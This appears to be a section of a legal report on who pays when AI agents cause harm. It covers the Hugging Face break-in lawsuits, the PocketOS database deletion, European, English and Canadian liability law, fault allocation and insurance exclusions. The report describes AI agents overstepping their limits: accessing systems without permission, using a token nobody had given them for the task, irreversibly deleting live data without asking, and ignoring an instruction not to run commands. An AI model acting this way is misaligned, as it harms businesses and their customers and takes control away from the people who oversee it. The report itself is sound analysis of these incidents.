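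LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. It also wants its legal fees, but it does not ask for damages. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting.

#### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone,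 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

#### Whether Hugging Face would be paid

Neither suit seems likely to cover Hugging Face's costs from the break-in, although the attorney general argues in the complaint that businesses should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe AI experiments. Civil penalties go to public funds. The Unfair Competition Law can make a defendant return money it took from a victim, but OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent on the cleanup. An order to give up profits would depend on what OpenAI gained, and an order to abate a nuisance would require removing a continuing danger.

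Hugging Face could sue on its own behalf under the computer access act, which lets the owner of a computer or of data claim compensation for a violation, including the reasonable cost of checking what an intruder changed. But it would have to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. LASST has the same difficulty. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's employees or officers.

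### California's computer access act in the booking example

Of the statutes above, this act best fits the deletion itself. It expressly covers deleting data without permission, and a claimant doesn't have to own the computer. A rental business in California that could prove it owned its reservations could sue for compensation without a contract. It would still have to show that the act lets it recover lost bookings as well as the cost of investigating and restoring the records.

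It is harder to show that the vendor knowingly accessed the database and deleted the records without permission. The deployer installed the agent and let it into its systems, so the vendor would argue that the access was authorised and that the agent merely made a mistake while using it. Section 1714.46 would stop the vendor from blaming the agent's autonomy, but it would not prove that the vendor acted knowingly. In the booking example, the claim would probably fail.

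A ruling for LASST on willful blindness could help the rental businesses, because it might then be enough to show that the vendor deliberately ignored reports of its agents misusing passwords. A court would still have to decide whether the deployer's permission covered what the agent did. That question did not arise at Hugging Face, because nobody there had given OpenAI's agents access.

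## The same claim outside the United States

If the deployer and its 200 customers were in Munich, Manchester or Toronto, each rental business would still have a contract with the deployer and none with the vendor. Most courts in Europe and Canada are about as reluctant as American ones to hold a company liable for pure economic loss to a business it has no contract with, though French courts are an exception. The claim against the deployer would differ more, because English and German judges can strike down liability caps in business contracts that American courts would normally enforce. European courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so an American vendor could face any of these rules.

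### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers, so a vendor could not avoid liability by hosting the agent on its own servers.

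The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one until a correction in May 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by the same date, and in early December it was unclear how many would. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

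Every company in the chain is a possible defendant. The vendor is a manufacturer, and so is a deployer that puts its own name on the agent. The model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. Contracts cannot limit what any of them owes an injured person, so the two caps in the booking example would not limit that person's claim.

#### Proving a defect

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

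The directive also makes these facts easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If an agent deleted a live database while fixing a login problem, that could well count as an obvious malfunction.

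If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In most cases, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

#### Who may claim, and for what

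These rules would suit the rental businesses very well, but Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons. A rental company therefore has no claim. A sole trader who rents out cars under her own name is a natural person, but she would also need one of the kinds of damage listed in Article 6:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner used the property exclusively for professional purposes;
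- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

Her reservations are business data, so she gets nothing for them. The exclusion is stricter for data than for property. If she also uses her van for family trips, damage to it can count, but damage to a customer list that she also uses as her private address book probably can't. The directive covers financial losses only when they result from listed damage, and the damage that caused her lost bookings is not listed. The people waiting at the counter would probably fail too, because the rental business used the records of their reservations professionally.

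ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents in general. It points out that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money.

Member states cannot give consumers and other natural persons more or less protection than the directive does, but they may keep their other grounds of liability. In Moteurs Leroy Somer (2009), a case about a fire in a Lyon hospital's generator, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old directive allowed national law to provide compensation for damage to business property. The same reasoning should apply under the new directive. A rental company relying on such a national rule would still have to persuade a court that its reservations were property.

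### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Companies could have used the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims for any loss that national law already compensated. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. That would have made a negligence claim easier to prove, but would not have created a duty of care where national law had none.

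In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules, although Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects already looked poor. Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the file, blamed industry lobbying, but the Parliament was itself divided. Its internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 that May, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025.

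The argument resumed after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

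Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, blaming "big reluctance" among national governments. He pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as existing protection. Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objects that fines under that act can punish a company without compensating anyone. Benifei is right about the rental businesses, which would get nothing from either law. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement.

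### France

French tort law has no general bar on recovering pure economic loss, and an outsider who loses money because of a breach of contract can sue the party that broke it. In 2020 France's highest court applied this rule to a fire at a power plant on the island of Réunion. The fire shut down a sugar factory, and another sugar company had to process some of its cane. The second company's insurer paid for that company's operating losses and could sue the power company, although neither the insurer nor the second company had a contract with it.

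A rental business could use the same argument if the agent's failure put the vendor in breach of its contract with the deployer. But in July 2024 the court's commercial chamber held that a defendant can rely on the contract's liability limits against an outsider who sues this way. The vendor's cap would probably apply, leaving $300 for each rental business.

### Germany

German tort law is closer to American law. Section 823 of the Civil Code covers careless injury to a person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights, but does not list purely financial loss. German courts have partly filled this gap with contract law.

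#### Contracts that protect third parties

In a well-known 1976 case, a girl slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while with her mother. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let her claim under contract law, although only her mother was going to buy anything. Lawyers call this a contract with protective effect for third parties. It entitles the outsider to reasonable care, but not to the goods or services. Courts also apply it to financial losses, for example when a buyer relies on a careless valuation that the seller commissioned.

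The outsider generally has to meet four conditions:

1. A failure in the contract's performance exposes the outsider to much the same risk as the customer.
2. The customer has a legitimate interest in protecting the outsider.
3. The supplier could recognise both of these facts when it made the contract.
4. The outsider needs the protection because it has no equivalent contract claim of its own.

If the agent handles reservations for the deployer's customers, a rental business has a fair argument on the first three requirements. It would probably fail the fourth, because it can claim against the deployer. In 1978 the Federal Court of Justice similarly refused to let a subtenant rely on the main lease, because the subtenant had a claim against the tenant.

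A rental business would argue that it needs protection from the vendor because a claim against the deployer limited to $3,000 is not equivalent to one for $15,000. That argument becomes much weaker if the cap is invalid, because the business can then claim its full $15,000 from the deployer. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and they generally don't let a company limit its liability for carelessly breaching a core duty to less than the typical foreseeable loss. Keeping reservations safe is arguably the core duty of a booking service.

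German law also presumes that a party that broke its contract was at fault, so the deployer would have to prove it took reasonable care.

#### The ruling on Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026, one of Munich's regional courts ruled on a complaint by two related publishing companies about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). Searching for the publisher's name with the German word for a scam returned a summary with the answer yes and a description of subscription traps and changing company names. The summary had mixed the publisher up with unrelated businesses.

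German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it organised the material in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that this did not remove liability and that the summary gave users no reason to doubt it.

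The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages, and this kind of order does not require proof of fault. Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the company still argues that people can verify the answers. The Federal Court of Justice may address the issue first in another case, since an appeals court in Hamm has allowed an appeal from its own ruling on AI-generated statements. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes both cases.

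The ruling does not help with deleted records. It is more useful to the rental businesses that the agent wrongly told they were fully booked, because the court rejected the idea that nobody is responsible for what an AI system writes. But the publishers had a right to their business reputation, which German tort law protects, whereas the misled rental businesses lost only money. The court also relied on Google both offering the system to users and controlling its algorithms. In the booking example, the deployer offers the system and the vendor controls the algorithms, so the ruling does not settle which of them made the statement.

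### England

English courts limit recovery for pure economic loss in much the same way. In Spartan Steel v. Martin (1973), contractors cut the power cable to a metal factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for a damaged batch of metal and £400 for the profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches during the power cut.

#### Assumption of responsibility

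The main exception resembles invited reliance. In Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1964), an advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable answer. The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had answered "without responsibility".

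In Caparo v. Dickman (1990), an investor took over a company after relying on accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the company's auditors owed the investor no duty, because the law requires audits to help shareholders supervise a company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. The judges discussed three requirements for a duty: foreseeable harm, a sufficiently close relationship, and a result that is fair, just and reasonable. In Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018), the Supreme Court warned lower courts not to treat these as a test for every case, and said they should start from earlier decisions and extend them in small steps.

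The closest earlier decision is Henderson v. Merrett (1995), about investors in the Lloyd's insurance market. Some had contracts only with an intermediary, but the House of Lords let them sue the agents who had carelessly managed their underwriting. Lord Goff called the Lloyd's arrangement unusual. A building's owner normally can't sue a subcontractor for economic loss, because the parties chose to deal through the main contractor. A vendor would compare itself to the subcontractor, and it would probably win in the deletion case. A rental business that received a false answer from a customer-facing agent would have a better claim, unless a notice beside the chat window had the same effect as the bank's disclaimer.

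The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. It is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

The statement concludes that existing law can resolve most AI disputes. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the statement's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes, more surprisingly, that supplying software updates could support an assumed duty of care by an application developer. A vendor that constantly updates its agent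 might therefore owe more than one that sells a finished program. But the vendor supplies those updates to the deployer, so a rental business would still have to show that the vendor had assumed responsibility to the deployer's customers.

#### Statutes on contracts

The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, such as "the deployer's customers". If the term purports to benefit those customers, the vendor has to show that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. This rule is easier for claimants than the Texas presumption against outsiders' rights, but many commercial contracts exclude the act in a single sentence. The vendor could also rely on its cap, so each business could again expect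 at most $300.

The rental businesses would do better to challenge the deployer's liability cap. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that deals on its own written standard terms can enforce a cap only if it was reasonable. In St Albans v. ICL (1996), an error in ICL's software led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low, which cost it about £1.3 million. ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The courts found this unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company with £50 million of insurance. A small deployer with little insurance could defend its $3,000 cap more easily.

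#### The Law Commission's proposals

Britain's strict liability rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers personal injury and some damage to private property. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose". The commission, which recommends changes to the law, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027.

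The Law Commission's provisional proposals would cover software and AI systems however a supplier delivers them, according to its *Product liability* page. They would also compensate people for destroyed data and for damage to property used both privately and professionally, and add a rebuttable presumption of defect. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027. It describes the regime as a consumer one, so the regime would probably still not cover a rental company's lost bookings.

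### Canada

Canada's Supreme Court has ruled on a chain of contracts much like the one in the booking example. In 1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods (2020), the franchisees of Mr. Sub sandwich shops had to use Maple Leaf meat under their agreements with Mr. Sub, but had no contract with Maple Leaf. In 2008 Maple Leaf recalled meat because of a listeria outbreak, and the shops ran short for six to eight weeks. The franchisees sued Maple Leaf for lost sales and damage to their reputation.

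The franchisees lost by five votes to four. The majority accepted that Maple Leaf had undertaken to supply safe meat, but held that this undertaking protected the health of the people who ate it, not the shops' profits. Canadian law lets some claimants recover the cost of removing a danger to people or property, but the franchisees' real complaint was about lost business. The majority also thought the franchisees could have protected themselves through the chain of contracts. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the franchisees had little control over those contracts and depended on a single supplier.

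The rental businesses would have trouble distinguishing this ruling, because their deployer corresponds to Mr. Sub and the vendor to Maple Leaf. They are arguably less vulnerable than the franchisees, since they can choose other booking software. A claim over a false answer would be stronger if the vendor had undertaken to give the deployer's customers accurate information. *Moffatt* does not help them against the vendor, because it concerned a deployer, Air Canada, and its own customer.

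*Maple Leaf* applies to Canada's common-law provinces. Quebec's civil code has no general rule against recovering pure economic loss, so a rental business there would have a better chance of compensation.

The table shows the most that each rental business could recover. It covers cases in which the agent deleted the records, except where it refers to a statement or an answer.

| Claim | Who can claim | Recoverable loss in the booking example |
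|---|---|---|
| EU: Product Liability Directive | Natural persons with a listed kind of damage | Nothing |
| France: tort claim for the vendor's breach of contract | Anyone who lost money because of the breach | Probably $300, from the vendor's cap |
| Germany: contract with protective effect | An outsider with no equivalent claim of its own | Probably nothing |
| Germany: contract with the deployer | The deployer's customer | $15,000 if the cap fails |
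| Germany: false AI statement, as in the Google ruling | The company whose reputation the statement harms | An order to stop; the court awarded no damages |
| England: negligence | Someone to whom the vendor assumed responsibility | Probably nothing for the deletion; up to $15,000 for a false answer |
| England: 1999 act | Someone the vendor's contract identifies and purports to benefit | $300, from the vendor's cap |
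| England: contract with the deployer | The deployer's customer | $15,000 if the cap is unreasonable; otherwise $3,000 |
| Canada, outside Quebec: negligence | Someone whose financial interests the vendor undertook to protect | Probably nothing for the deletion; up to $15,000 for a false answer |

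## Proving the claim and collecting the money

Even if a court accepts that the vendor in the booking example owed the rental businesses a duty of care, each business must still prove that the vendor was careless, that the carelessness caused its loss, and how much it lost. Then it has to collect from someone who can pay. A contract claim against the deployer avoids much of this work but is limited to $3,000.

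### What reasonable care means

A court would normally compare the vendor with a reasonably careful company in the same business. Judges often do this by weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

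With the 1% yearly chance assumed earlier, the expected loss in the booking example is $30,000 a year. Suppose the vendor could prevent nearly all such deletions by making the agent ask a person first. Leaving out that step would be careless if the interruptions would cost $5,000 a year, but not if they would cost $50,000. Nobody has reliable figures for how often agents delete live data, so in practice lawyers would argue from incidents like PocketOS.

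Some agents will fail even if the vendor took every sensible precaution, and in those cases the customer's negligence claim fails. Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. But usually the accident must be a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, and the defendant must have controlled its cause. A vendor would dispute both points, though a proposed malfunction doctrine would make the inference easier.

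#### Standards a court might use

No published standard settles what a careful vendor must do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and mostly describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks. The security group OWASP is more specific, listing "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models and recommending minimal permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. The startup AIUC has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's audits as attempts to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously.

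Industry practice is also evidence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before an agent runs certain commands. A vendor whose agent had no such check would have to explain why. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

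A company's prior knowledge of a problem may matter more than any standard. Crane writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict the agent's actions. The agent had deleted files after a user told it not to run anything. If that account is accurate, Anysphere knew months before the PocketOS deletion that its agent could ignore a direct instruction.

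Railway's later decision to delay deletions by 48 hours would be of limited use in court, because American courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Allowing this would discourage repairs. But Railway's dashboard already had the delay before the accident, and a claimant could use that to show that the precaution was practical and cheap.

### The records that show what happened

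The rental businesses would hold almost none of the evidence about the agent.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, project rules and chat history | What the deployer told the agent | Deployer, and sometimes the vendor |
| The vendor's built-in instructions and settings | What the vendor told it, and which actions needed approval | Vendor |
| Log of the agent's commands | What it did, in what order | Deployer or vendor |
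| Token and permission records | What access it had | Deployer and hosting company |
| Hosting company's request log | Which command arrived, when and with which token | Hosting company |
| Test results and earlier incident reports | What the vendor knew | Vendor |

A rental business should first write to every company involved and ask it to preserve these records. Companies routinely delete logs, and some business contracts require them to delete prompts quickly or never store them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it generally has to keep the relevant evidence, and a letter makes it hard for the company to deny that it expected one.

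The deployer is the easiest source of evidence. It may want to blame the vendor, as Crane did when he published the command the agent had sent, so a settlement with the deployer could include a promise to hand over its logs. After filing suit, the harmed business can demand documents from the defendants and subpoena other companies. Courts limit these demands based on what the case is worth, and a judge might not order a vendor to search years of test results for a $15,000 claim. The same request looks much more reasonable in a lawsuit that combines 200 claims.

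### Whether the carelessness caused the loss

The claimant must show that the loss would probably not have happened if the vendor had taken a particular precaution. Requiring an engineer's approval might not meet this test. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it answered that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that was true, an approval request might have read like a proposal to delete test data, and an engineer might well have approved it. A warning that named the live database would probably have prevented the deletion. A 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible even if the engineer had approved it.

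Several companies can cause the same loss. The PocketOS deletion happened because an agent attempted it, a token gave enough access, and the hosting system carried it out immediately. Removing any one of these would have prevented the loss, so each counts as a cause. The vendor could argue that the hosting company's conduct was so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation. That defence usually fails if a careful company would have anticipated the other party's mistake, and companies often store passwords and backups badly.

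### The "Acting with AI" proposal

Yao, of Stanford, proposes using the agent's logs to decide which existing legal rules apply. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, arguing that users treat an AI agent as if it shared their plans, and that harm follows when its actions depart from what they intended. Yao doesn't claim that the agent really shares those plans.

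| Type of interaction | Example | Rule Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step, as with a calculator | Ordinary law on defective products and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, with the agent carrying out a person's goal | A man asks for meetings at Davos, and his agent agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | Law on independent contractors, which often puts liability on the developer or deployer instead of the user |
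| Collaborative planning, with a person following the agent's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm although the user never asked for it | Strict product liability for the developer |

A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by asking four questions of the log:

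1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or commands connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

Yao's questions fit the PocketOS case fairly well, although Yao does not discuss it. The agent deleted the volume to fix a problem it met while pursuing its goal. It used a token that nobody had given it for the task and took an irreversible step without asking. Under Yao's test, the deletion is therefore collaborative planning with an unauthorised method. An unwanted method does not become drift if the log connects it to the original goal. This matters because a claimant would prefer to call the deletion drift, since nobody at PocketOS wanted anything deleted.

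Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. A developer would have to make the agent ask before high-risk actions, show how certain its advice is and where it came from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. This is the most useful part of the paper because a court can check for these features without judging how a language model reasons. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode would bear more of the blame. The rental businesses never made that choice, so the user's decision should not count against them.

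The classification is less convincing. It relies on the subgoals an agent states, which may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. If two agents deleted the same database, the one that produced the better explanation would fall under a different rule. The comparison with employment law is also incomplete. An employer can escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private errand, but that rule does not make anyone else strictly liable. Yao takes strict liability from product liability law, which usually requires injury or property damage. Classifying the deletion as drift would therefore not exempt the rental businesses' claims from the economic loss rule.

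Yao wants courts to hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them. Federal courts currently let a jury presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A vendor that never recorded its agent's commands has not destroyed anything, so this part of the proposal would change the law considerably. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions and that users may click through confirmation requests out of habit. Yao also acknowledges that the framework does not help when the liable company has no money.

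### Dividing the fault

Most American states let a jury assign each party a percentage of the fault. On the PocketOS record, a jury could assign some fault to each of the four companies.

| Company | Case against it | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model developer | Its model acted against written rules | It did not control the permissions or the commands available |
| Anysphere, vendor | It advertised guardrails and reportedly knew of earlier failures | PocketOS chose how to run the agent and where to keep its passwords |
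| Railway, hosting company | It deleted live data at once, and the backups appeared to go too | It carried out a valid command from a customer's account |
| PocketOS, deployer | It left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere | Railway did not make the token's powers clear |

Railway and Anysphere look the most exposed to liability. Abdelwahab concedes that the token had the broadest of Railway's four kinds of access, which covered everything in the account. Crane adds that Railway had promoted a connection for AI agents the day before the deletion, so it could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent was sending it commands. Anthropic would probably bear the smallest share unless the claimant could show that it knew of a specific flaw in the model and didn't disclose it.

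*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests drawing a graph of how each party's choices contributed to what the AI system did, and treating the system's safety features as evidence of how careful its makers were. Such a graph could help a jury see that PocketOS chose where to store the token and Railway chose what the token could do, but it would not show how to turn those choices into percentages of fault.

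The percentages matter most when one party can't pay or doesn't have to. Suppose the booking example also involved a hosting company, all the companies owed the rental businesses a duty, and a jury assigned 35% of the fault to the vendor, 35% to the host and 30% to the deployer. In Florida, each defendant pays only its own share. The vendor and host would each owe each rental business $5,250. The deployer's share would be $4,500, but its contract limits its liability to $3,000, so each business would collect $13,500. Texas would give the same result because it makes a defendant liable for the others' shares only if its own share exceeds 50%. In California, each business could normally collect all its economic loss from the vendor, which would then have to pursue the others.

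### Proving lost profits

Courts award lost profit, which is lost sales minus the costs the business avoided. If a car rental business lost 150 rental days at $120 each, its sales fell by $18,000. If it saved $20 a day on cleaning, card fees and wear, its lost profit was $15,000. It must also subtract whatever it earned by renting the same cars to walk-in customers.

The claimant has to prove the loss with reasonable certainty, and an owner's confident estimate is not enough. In Holt Atherton v. Heine (1992), a couple testified that they had lost $200,000 because a company took too long to repair their bulldozer. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the award because the couple had not identified which contracts they lost or what profit they would have made. Proving a loss is even harder for a new business because it has no earlier years to compare.

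The deletion makes this proof difficult because the deleted records were the best evidence of the missing bookings. But in Bigelow v. RKO (1946), a competition case about film distribution, the US Supreme Court accepted a reasonable estimate of a cinema's losses because the defendants' wrongdoing had made an exact figure impossible. A rental business could base its estimate on card payments, confirmation emails, calendar entries and its sales in the same weeks of earlier years.

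Those sources are also relevant to the duty to limit the loss, which lawyers call mitigation. A claimant can't recover money it could have saved by taking reasonable steps after the failure. If a day of phone calls would have saved $4,000 in bookings and the business did nothing, it can recover only $11,000. If it made the calls, it can claim the reasonable cost of the staff time, even if the calls achieved little. PocketOS's customers did this kind of work when they rebuilt reservations by hand. The vendor could separately argue that the business was careless not to keep a printed copy before the deletion.

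### Bringing a claim worth $15,000

An expert witness on AI agents could easily cost more than the amount one rental business lost. American claimants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, and a lawyer who works for a third of the award would earn $5,000 from a successful $15,000 claim. Few lawyers would accept an untested negligence case on those terms.

Small claims courts are cheaper, but their limits vary. A Texas justice court can hear claims up to $20,000, so a business there could sue for its full loss. California limits a company to $6,250. These courts work well for a $3,000 contract claim against the deployer, if the contract allows it. They work poorly for a dispute about the vendor's testing, because claimants get little access to the other side's documents.

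#### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few claimants sue for everyone in the same position. They must show, among other things, that common questions outweigh individual ones. The 200 rental businesses in the deletion case have a good argument that they do, because one command harmed all of them and the evidence about the vendor is the same. Each business would still have to prove its own loss, but courts often allow a class action anyway if a common method can calculate the losses.

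A claim based on the false answer about a full fleet is stronger in many states but harder to bring as a class action, because each business must show that it believed the message and turned customers away as a result. Differences between state laws make a nationwide class difficult to sustain for either claim, as a federal appeals court found in Castano v. American Tobacco (1996) when it decertified a nationwide class of smokers. The rental businesses could propose a separate class for each state or file one ordinary lawsuit with many named claimants.

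Defendants often prefer federal court, and federal law usually lets them move a class action there if more than $5 million is in dispute. A $3 million case would normally stay in state court.

#### Arbitration

The deployer's contract may require individual arbitration, but the vendor never signed it. In Kramer v. Toyota (2013), Prius owners had signed dealer contracts with arbitration clauses. A federal appeals court refused to let Toyota enforce those clauses because the owners' claims against it did not depend on the contracts. A rental business suing the vendor in negligence could make the same argument. If it succeeded, the lack of a contract with the vendor, which makes a duty of care harder to establish, would help the businesses sue together. They would lose this advantage if they had accepted the vendor's terms to use the agent.

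### A defendant without assets

Even after the vendor's reimbursement, the deployer would have to find $540,000 for its customers just as many of them were leaving.

If the deployer went bankrupt, lenders with security over its assets would normally be paid first. If that left $150,000 and the customers were the only other creditors, each would receive $750 instead of $3,000. They could not normally collect the rest from the deployer's owners.

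### Insurance

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, up to the policy's limit. It can compensate customers when the deployer is insolvent, but it doesn't give them a claim they would otherwise lack. If the $3,000 caps are enforceable, the deployer's insurer will pay each customer no more than $3,000.

#### What the new exclusions remove

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default, as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. Insurers now worry that one faulty system could cause thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies:

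- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies covering products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. An agent that writes a delete command easily meets that definition.

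But these exclusions change little for the booking example. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, removes cover only for injury and property damage. General liability policies did not usually cover a customer's purely financial loss anyway.

Errors and omissions policies are more important because they cover customers' financial losses from a company's mistakes. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes wording from some insurers that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. A deployer with that clause would probably have no cover for the deletion. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes milder restrictions,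 such as lower limits for AI losses and a duty to disclose how the business uses AI.

It is unclear how many policies contain such terms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from general liability policies. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. In July 2026 Joe Lam of Verisk, the Insurance Services Office's parent company, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes.

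Most cyber policies cover losses from a security event such as a break-in, but an agent can cause a loss while using access its owner gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. A deployer in PocketOS's position could argue that its agent used a password nobody had given it for the task. Most cyber insurers in the report were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions.

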